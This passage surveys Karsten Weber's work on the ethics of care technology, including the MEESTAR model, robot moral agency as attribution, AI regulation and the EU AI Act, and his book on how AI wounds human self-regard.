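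Strenge and Schack combine MEESTAR with "worth maps" in AWOSE, a method for software teams that work in short cycles. The maps help a team prioritize tasks and design options according to their ethical implications, and they include the desired positive outcomes that MEESTAR leaves out. Strenge and Schack demonstrated the method on smart glasses that support older people and people with particular disabilities.

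Weber worries most about MEESTAR's list of dimensions. In his chapter in Karafillidis and Weidner's *Developing Support Technologies*, he concedes that a ready-made list can steer participants. They may overlook other values, and they adopt someone else's idea of what the listed ones mean. Participants in student and development projects repeatedly questioned the selection and wanted better reasons for it, though Weber calls this evidence anecdotal. The dimension of self-understanding caused the most debate. He defends it as a prompt for people to consider, among other things, how a technology may change their own profession.

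In the extended version, MEESTAR², the people affected therefore negotiate which dimensions matter before they rate the technology. To find possible dimensions, Weber recommends value sensitive design, an approach associated with Batya Friedman that identifies the values a design could affect. Since projects rarely have much money for ethics, he suggests starting from the existing literature on similar technologies. The dimensions no longer have to be moral in a narrow sense, so usability qualifies if the participants value it. This means the model can also be used in factories, for instance, where robots work beside people and speed may conflict with safety.

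Letting each group negotiate its own list answers the complaint that a fixed list steers the discussion, but it also removes a protection. With a fixed list, a group has to discuss privacy even when nobody wants to. If an insurer, an engineer and a therapist negotiate the list while a man with aphasia sits silently among them, they may add usability and leave out privacy. Legal requirements would cover the worst cases. A simpler safeguard would be to keep the original seven dimensions as a minimum and let each group add to them.

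Who takes part therefore matters even more in MEESTAR² than in the first version. Weber treats the model as a kind of discourse ethics, in which a technology is morally acceptable if the participants, under certain conditions, judge it to be good. He does not spell out those conditions in the chapter, though much depends on them. A nurse may hesitate to contradict her employer, and people with advanced dementia cannot take part. For people who can no longer decide, the 2013 guidelines require consultation with relatives or legal carers, but a relative can have interests of her own, as the daughter in the example does.

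Weber also advises "selling" MEESTAR² to engineers as a way of finding out what stakeholders require. This is shrewd, since engineers are used to collecting requirements. But they are also used to trading requirements off against cost, and a person's claim to be left alone in her bedroom should not be traded off in that way.

Another difficulty is that the original procedure forbids comparing the case being rated with a hypothetical alternative. For many old people the alternative to a monitored flat is a nursing home. According to the report itself, staying at home with less privacy may be the higher form of self-determination. A group that rates the flat at level III without considering the nursing home has learned little about what to do. By 2018 Weber wanted the model to show the advantages and drawbacks of every option considered, including low-tech and temporary ones. This is a clear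 improvement, although he does not present it as a correction.

### MEESTAR among other methods

Weber compares MEESTAR with the Ethical Matrix, a method that Ben Mepham applied to novel foods in a 2000 article. The matrix uses Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of medical ethics. Weber finds that six of MEESTAR's seven dimensions fit under these principles. Self-determination and privacy belong to autonomy, care and participation to beneficence (doing good), safety to non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and justice to the principle of the same name. The seventh, self-understanding, has no obvious place. This suggests that MEESTAR's originality lies less in its values than in its levels and perspectives, and in having the people concerned do the rating.

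Weber co-wrote a 2018 review with W. Reijers and others of methods for practising ethics in research and innovation, which distinguishes methods for emerging technologies, for design work, and for technologies already in use. MEESTAR fits best in the design group, since Weber wants people to apply it repeatedly during design, but according to the 2013 report, users are also expected to return to it after a system is installed. In a survey of approaches to the ethics of robots, Krenn (2015) notes that MEESTAR starts from an application, assistive systems for people in need, whereas other approaches start from the robot as an agent.

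### What a care robot should and should not do

Weber wrote a 2019 chapter that offers a "normative stocktaking" of robotics in nursing and health care, and a 2022 article with Frommeld on the ethical requirements that nursing scholars place on care robots. According to OTH Regensburg, he also sat on the ethics boards of three projects between 2017 and 2020. One developed a bedside robot to get intensive-care patients moving early, another built robots for people with severe motor impairments, and the third worked on a training and communication system for patients with severe brain damage.

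Weber's general position, clearest in the MEESTAR texts, is that people should ask in each situation whether technology is the solution at all and whether it needs all the data it collects. He neither approves of care technology unconditionally nor rejects it outright. The 2013 report supports openness on the grounds that technology has always extended what people can do for each other, and that some patients prefer a machine to a human helper when a situation embarrasses them. A woman who would rather have a device than a stranger help her in the bathroom is exercising her self-determination, and objecting in the name of human warmth would override it.

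The same report opposes the idea that machines could relieve a society of the duty to care. Manzeschke and colleagues found signs that assistive systems might replace human attention, and they blamed the false hopes people attach to the technology rather than the technology itself. This may understate the technology's role. They say elsewhere in the report that developing a particular system already involves a moral decision, and a robot built to work without a human caller encourages the hopes they criticise.

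They also doubted that the technology would save staff. Many of the planned systems needed a lot of personnel, and maintenance might create new and more expensive jobs. Their strongest example is "instant care", in which helpers come at short notice when an older person needs them. Professional staff could probably not manage this, so providers were planning to involve volunteers and neighbours. But the people with enough free time are mainly those with little or no paid work, so one vulnerable group would end up looking after another.

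A telepresence robot does fairly well by these standards, because a human therapist still provides the care and just doesn't have to travel. Robots that act without a person controlling them remotely are harder to justify, and the case for them depends partly on whether a machine can be responsible for anything.

Weber also objects to how the industry portrays its customers. He writes that trade fairs and websites show dazzlingly fit seniors, while old age often means illness, infirmity and dependence. He wants applied ethics to show both sides. The guidelines similarly warn against portraying old people only as frail or only as vigorous and disciplined, since either portrayal can become a norm that people feel they have to meet.

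His recent work on care adds culture and power to these concerns. In 2013 the MEESTAR team had already asked how to introduce assistive systems to people with a migration background, whose ideas of privacy may differ. Hanna Brandt, Christian Heidl and Weber returned to cultural influences on the acceptance of care technology in a 2024 chapter. In 2026 the three edited *Pflegekultur im Wandel* ("Care Culture in Transition"), a volume on digital technologies, power structures and migration in the health sector. Such power structures can also decide who is invited to a MEESTAR workshop and who speaks there.

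## Robots and AI as moral agents, and what AI does to human self-image

It is clear who is acting when a therapist steers a care robot remotely, but if the robot selects its own movements, people may ask whether it is a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible. Weber took up the ethics of robots before he worked on care technology. In 2006 he co-edited "Ethics in Robotics", an issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics*, with D. Cerqui and J. Weber. According to Karsten Weber's publication list, he also sits on the journal's editorial board.

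"Ethics in robotics" can refer to how people ought to build and use robots, such as whether an army may deploy armed ones. People ask similar questions about nuclear power without assuming that a reactor has duties. The phrase can also refer to whether a robot could itself have duties, or whether people could owe it anything.

### Autonomy and morality as attributions

In 2013 Weber published "What is it like to encounter an autonomous artificial agent?" in the journal *AI & Society*. The title adapts "What is it like to be a bat?", a 1974 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a complete physical description of a bat would leave out what its experience is like for the bat. Weber changes "be" to "encounter", which shifts the question from the machine's experience to that of the person who meets it.

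A 2018 chapter, "Autonomie und Moralität als Zuschreibung" ("Autonomy and Morality as Attribution"), names a position on such encounters. To attribute autonomy to something is to treat it as autonomous, whether or not anyone can show that it is. The general case for this position owes much to Alan Turing, who remarked in 1950 that people cannot check whether others think and politely assume that they do. Applied to moral agency, and in a general form rather than Weber's own wording, it goes roughly like this:

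1. Nobody can directly observe whether another being is autonomous or has a moral sense. One can only observe what it does.
2. This is as true of other people as of machines.
3. People nevertheless hold each other responsible, without first settling what goes on inside.
4. So in practice, whether someone counts as a moral agent depends on what others attribute to them.
5. A machine may behave so much like a person that people attribute autonomy and morality to it too.
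6. They then have the same grounds for treating it as a moral agent as they have with each other.

The last step is the weakest. People have other grounds for believing that their neighbours have a moral sense, since neighbours have similar bodies and brains and grew up in much the same way. A chatbot has learned from the writings of people who felt guilty, so it could write that it feels guilty whether or not it felt anything. Courts also care about what goes on inside a person, and may ask a psychiatrist whether a defendant was able to understand what he was doing. This counts against the possible reply that nobody thinks about brains when blaming a neighbour.

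Step 4 is also ambiguous. It may mean only that attribution explains how people come to treat something as an agent, which is plausible and leaves open whether they are right. Or it may mean that being an agent is just being treated as one.

The stronger reading has difficulty explaining moral standing, which a being has if others owe it consideration for its own sake. (A baby has moral standing but is not yet a moral agent.) Slaveholders denied full standing to the people they enslaved. If standing consists in attribution, it is hard to say what the slaveholders got wrong, since their society did not attribute full standing to enslaved people. A realist about moral status can easily answer that enslaved people did in fact have full standing, and the slaveholders denied it. But realism raises a difficulty about robots, because there may be a fact about a robot's standing that nobody can ever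 find out.

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, defends a related view. He criticises the approach he calls "standard", which bases moral standing on a being's properties, and looks instead at moral relations and at what makes it possible to ascribe moral status at all. He faces the same objection, because the relation between slaveholder and slave was also real.

Weber's other work fits the weaker reading better. He holds that knowingly causing avoidable harm is wrong under any morality, and in MEESTAR, his model for judging care technology, a group's verdict counts only if the group reached it under certain conditions. Both ideas assume standards by which a whole group can be mistaken. If he applies such standards to machines, people can be wrong to grant or refuse a robot moral standing. But the standards would then have to refer to properties of the robot, such as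 whether it can suffer or respond to reasons, which talk of attribution was supposed to avoid.

In 2014 Weber published an essay, in German and English versions, on the readiness to humanise machines. The German title refers to the "inevitability" of doing so, while the English one refers to its "(pretended) inevitableness", which leaves open whether people can avoid it. This matters because if people could not help humanising machines, there would be little point in criticising them for it, and critics would have to turn to the designers who give a device a face and a voice.

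### When a machine does harm

Suppose that a robot in a nursing home gives a resident someone else's tablets and she falls ill. The home says that the robot made a wrong decision. On an attribution view, the home is attributing a decision to the robot, not reporting a fact about it that settles the matter. The resident's family can reject that attribution and ask who could have prevented the mistake. Perhaps the manufacturer tested the face recognition on too few old people, or the manager ended the rounds on which a nurse checked the tablets.

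There are good reasons not to hold a robot responsible. It cannot pay compensation, and blaming it will not make anyone more careful next time. Its lack of feelings does not settle the question, since the law holds companies responsible and they have no feelings either. But a company has assets and people who can change how it works. A robot would need something like an insurance fund, and somebody would have to pay into it.

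A less comfortable consequence of the same view is that a manufacturer gains by encouraging the public to think of its product as autonomous because, on this view, responsibility belongs to whatever people assign it to. Critics can use the view to object to this, but they may not succeed.

A 2020 commentary by H. Gerhards, Weber and two colleagues in the *American Journal of Bioethics* applies to such cases. According to its title, machine-learning applications in health care "are no stand-alone systems but part of an ecosystem", and therefore need a broader assessment. An inspector who examined only the robot in the example would miss that the round had been abolished.

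### Machine ethics and the debate on AI ethics

In 2018 Weber and the philosopher Thomas Zoglauer also wrote "Maschinenethik und Technikethik" ("Machine Ethics and the Ethics of Technology") for a handbook. They had already published a book on human enhancement, *Verbesserte Menschen* ("Improved Humans", 2015). The ethics of technology concerns what people should build and how they should use it, while machine ethics concerns whether and how a machine could itself take moral considerations into account, for example when a self-driving car has to choose between two dangerous manoeuvres.

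If morality is something people attribute to machines, machine ethics and the ethics of technology overlap more than they seem to. Somebody decided which considerations the car's software would weigh, or chose the data from which it learned them, and assessing that choice is ordinary ethics of technology. Machine ethics would have a separate subject only if a machine could reach moral judgements that nobody had built into it, even indirectly.

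In 2019 Weber wrote an essay for the philosophy blog *praefaktisch* titled "AI and Ethics: Contradictions and Errors of an Important Debate". He makes some of his complaints about that debate most clearly in a chapter on regulation, written with the technology assessment researcher Nadine Kleine for Heinlein and Huchler's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft* (2024). Weber and Kleine find the philosophical debate very abstract. Many documents on AI are voluntary ethical guidelines, and most give developers few concrete instructions. Weber had examined the limits of such codes in 2002, while helping to revise one for German computer scientists.

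Weber and Kleine argue that basing the rules on human rights does not solve the problem. Many countries accept these rights, which is an advantage, but states have continued to violate them in large numbers since the Universal Declaration of 1948, and a principle that no institution enforces has very limited practical use. They conclude that any debate about norms for AI is also a debate about whether institutions can enforce them. They are right about enforcement but somewhat underrate principles. Victims and campaigners appeal to human rights long before any court will hear them, and a legislature needs some idea of what it wants to enforce.

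### Regulating AI

Weber and Kleine doubted that national rules could work when companies develop and use AI worldwide. Supranational rules have a wider reach but are harder to enforce. They expected most from the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote, around mid-2022. It would apply to anyone who wants to use AI systems in the EU, so, like the EU's data protection law, it would have effects far beyond Europe.

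The draft sorted applications by the risk they pose to people's rights. It prohibited those with an unacceptable risk and set out steps that providers of high-risk systems must complete. Weber and Kleine found that the parties to the debate largely agreed on regulating applications rather than technologies. The parties disagreed about the draft's very broad definition of AI, which closed loopholes but, according to critics in business, covered too much ordinary software. They also disagreed about disclosure, because checking a system for bias requires seeing its algorithms and data, which companies regard as trade secrets, and about police use of remote biometric identification.

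Weber and Kleine defend the broad definition by remarking that victims of discrimination hardly care whether simple statistics or deep learning caused it. The agreement on applications has held up less well, because the act the EU adopted in 2024 places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models, which have no single application by which to judge their risk.

Weber and Kleine also ask who takes part in the debate. Employees, patients, consumers and citizens have the most at stake, but they take part only through associations and other representatives. Although representation is normal in a parliamentary democracy, Weber and Kleine still suspect a deficit of legitimacy, given how drastically AI is supposed to change people's lives.

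Weber and Kleine count scientific institutions among the "intermediate actors", which prepare and spread knowledge and are supposed to help balance the other parties' interests. The public expects these institutions to be disinterested, an ideal that the sociologist Robert Merton formulated in 1942. Yet governments and companies finance much of their work. Weber and Kleine therefore think critical questions are justified, and those questions also apply to Weber's own institute.

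Regulation also works indirectly. A German law that subsidises digital technology in hospitals may lead them to buy AI systems even if lawmakers did not have AI in mind, and once a hospital has built its routines around a system, moving away from it is expensive. Professional codes and training rules have similar effects, although no parliament voted on many of them. Weber and Kleine therefore advise modest expectations of any single law.

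They call it inconsistent to think that technology develops on its own and people can only adapt to it, because people who adapt to AI change the conditions of its use, and so probably the technology as well. This argument shows that people have some influence on AI, but not that they can steer it, since the people in a crowd also influence where it moves without any of them being in control.

Weber and Kleine noted that early forecasts of massive job losses had so far not come true, but they did not conclude that the danger had passed. They wanted regulation to ease the transition for workers and society rather than try to prevent the use of AI. Their assessment predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

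### How AI sets norms for people

AI can also regulate people. Translation software that turns "nurse" into the German word for a female nurse and "physician" into the word for a male doctor repeats a stereotype and may strengthen it among users. Weber and Kleine refer to Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a conflict over her research on such biases. On this account, a biased system gives wrong results and also influences what people consider normal. Weber had already written about technology's power over norms in the magazine pieces "The Normative Force of Technology" (2017) and "The Power of Machine Morality" (2020).

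Weber and Kleine add that if a system tells its users what to do, it becomes doubtful whether one can still speak of the users' *actions*. They have in mind self-driving cars and social media as well as work. People might then stop attributing agency to each other, which is the reverse of attributing it to a machine. For example, a clerk might approve whatever loans the software recommends. If a customer complains, the clerk may say that the system decided, and everyone around him may find this reasonable. He is still able to make the decision himself, but others no longer expect him to, and after some years he may not expect it either.

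### Public hopes and fears

In *Künstliche Intelligenz, Medizin, Ethik*, the preface to their 2022 volume on AI and health, Weber and Sonar describe a public debate that swings between euphoria and fear, while some participants deny that AI exists. Weber takes much the same view in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Kränkung* (2025), where he calls the debate Manichaean because it presents AI either as good and about to save the world or as evil and about to destroy everyone. He says cautious voices get little attention, and he is particularly irritated by people who warn loudly of the dangers of AI while spending vast sums on developing it.

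Weber has little patience with the fear that AI will seize power, which he thinks reveals a lot about society and little about the technology. He describes this as the fear of an AI that tries to rule the world "with an Austrian accent", an allusion to Arnold Schwarzenegger's role in the *Terminator* films. He would rather people worried about AI's enormous consumption of resources and about fake news that disrupts public debate and decisions. He sees AI above all as an instrument of power for those who are already powerful, and he stresses that these effects are noticeable today.

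This explains where the images come from, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, since Hollywood can exaggerate a real danger. Someone can fear that people will lose control of very capable AI systems without believing in robots with human malice, because a system that pursues a badly chosen goal could be enough. Weber's own earlier work gives him a reason to take this fear seriously. In his 2007 lecture on technology assessment, he wanted people to be prepared for consequences they could not have imagined, and in 2022 he published a chapter on whether fear is a bad adviser for detecting the effects of technology early. His point about power is stronger and doesn't depend on his point about the images, because a company or government could misuse AI that remained entirely under its control.

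Weber has also looked for precedents. An article from the late 2010s compares people's hopes and fears about computers between the 1960s and 1980s with what changed in administration and politics. In early 2024 he published "The History of Artificial Intelligence – a History of Disappointments". The title suits the field's first decades, when researchers repeatedly promised more than they could deliver and funders repeatedly lost patience. As of late 2026, it is already dated as a description of AI in general, because AI systems have become far more capable since it was published.

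### A wound to self-regard

*Kränkung* is hard to translate. It means an injury to someone's sense of their own worth, as when a person learns that colleagues do not value her work. *How artificial intelligence is changing our self-image*, OTH Regensburg's English notice about the book, uses "offence", which sounds too much like an insult. "A wound to self-regard" is closer. The book's subtitle is "The Loss of Human Distinctiveness".

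Weber begins with Harold Wilson, who in 1963, a year before he became British prime minister, promised that the "white heat" of a scientific revolution would transform the country. Weber thinks resistance to this programme came from people who expected large gains in productivity to eliminate many jobs. He concludes that technology brings losses, and sometimes wounds, along with its gains. He admits that this isn't very original, but thinks it worth repeating in a polarised debate. He focuses on the losses that concern how people see themselves and keeps the economic ones in the background.

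Weber distinguishes his book, which deals only with losses caused by AI, from *Verlust* ("Loss", 2024) by the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, which covers many kinds of loss in modern societies. He cheerfully admits that he had time to read only Reckwitz's table of contents, and wonders whether ChatGPT might summarise the rest for him, as it does for his students.

According to Weber, the debate about AI changed in 2022. Until then it had mostly been among experts, who discussed economic opportunities and risks. That June, Blake Lemoine, who worked on Google's chatbot LaMDA, claimed that it had become conscious, and the old dispute about whether machines can think became public again. The release of ChatGPT a few months later intensified the debate. People were now discussing what distinguishes humans from other living things and from technology. Lemoine's claim is also an example of attributing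 consciousness to a machine, since he could observe only what the chatbot wrote.

Weber suggests that AI can join a series of earlier wounds to human self-image. Copernicus removed humanity from the centre of the universe, and later humans lost their special status among living things. Sigmund Freud set out a similar series in 1917, also using the word *Kränkung*: Copernicus, then Darwin, then his own psychoanalysis, according to which people are not masters even of their own minds. Weber probably had this list in mind. AI would fit after Freud's third wound because it too concerns the mind, where humans might have hoped to remain unique.

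In the university's notice, Weber says that AI will in the long term challenge "our self-image as autonomous beings". He links this to the loss of distinctiveness, but the two are different. Distinctiveness is comparative, so a machine can take it away simply by being good at something. Autonomy isn't, so a chess player chooses her moves as freely as before even though a program would choose better ones. She loses autonomy only if she starts to play what the program recommends, like the clerk with his loans. AI could therefore end human uniqueness without reducing people's autonomy, and a fairly stupid system could reduce their autonomy, if they obeyed it, without making them less unique.

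The thesis is also hard to reconcile with the book's chapter on the history of AI's disappointments, since a technology that keeps failing to match people ought to reassure them. Weber can answer that AI has affected people's self-image for more than sixty years and that its promises alone may have been unsettling. Still, a wound to human self-image becomes more plausible as AI succeeds, so recent progress has strengthened this part of his account as much as it has weakened the part about disappointments.

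Weber mainly wants to describe these changes, though he concedes that the book probably also contains value judgements. Whether people feel wounded is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between groups, such as doctors and patients. In 2020 Weber and four colleagues published an overview of how AI might unsettle physicians' understanding of their own role. A radiologist who has been respected for twenty years for her skill at reading scans may feel hurt when a program reads them better, while her patients may simply be glad of it.

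The loss of a special position does not have to hurt, either. Weber admires the astronomer Carl Sagan, whose *Pale Blue Dot* has a chapter on "the great demotions" of humanity. In Weber's reading, Sagan cuts people down to the right size while paying tribute to them and their planet. Weber writes that people do not have to exalt themselves to understand how wonderful the world is. He leaves room for this response in his own book, where the title of the chapter on loss and wounds also includes "insight into not being special".
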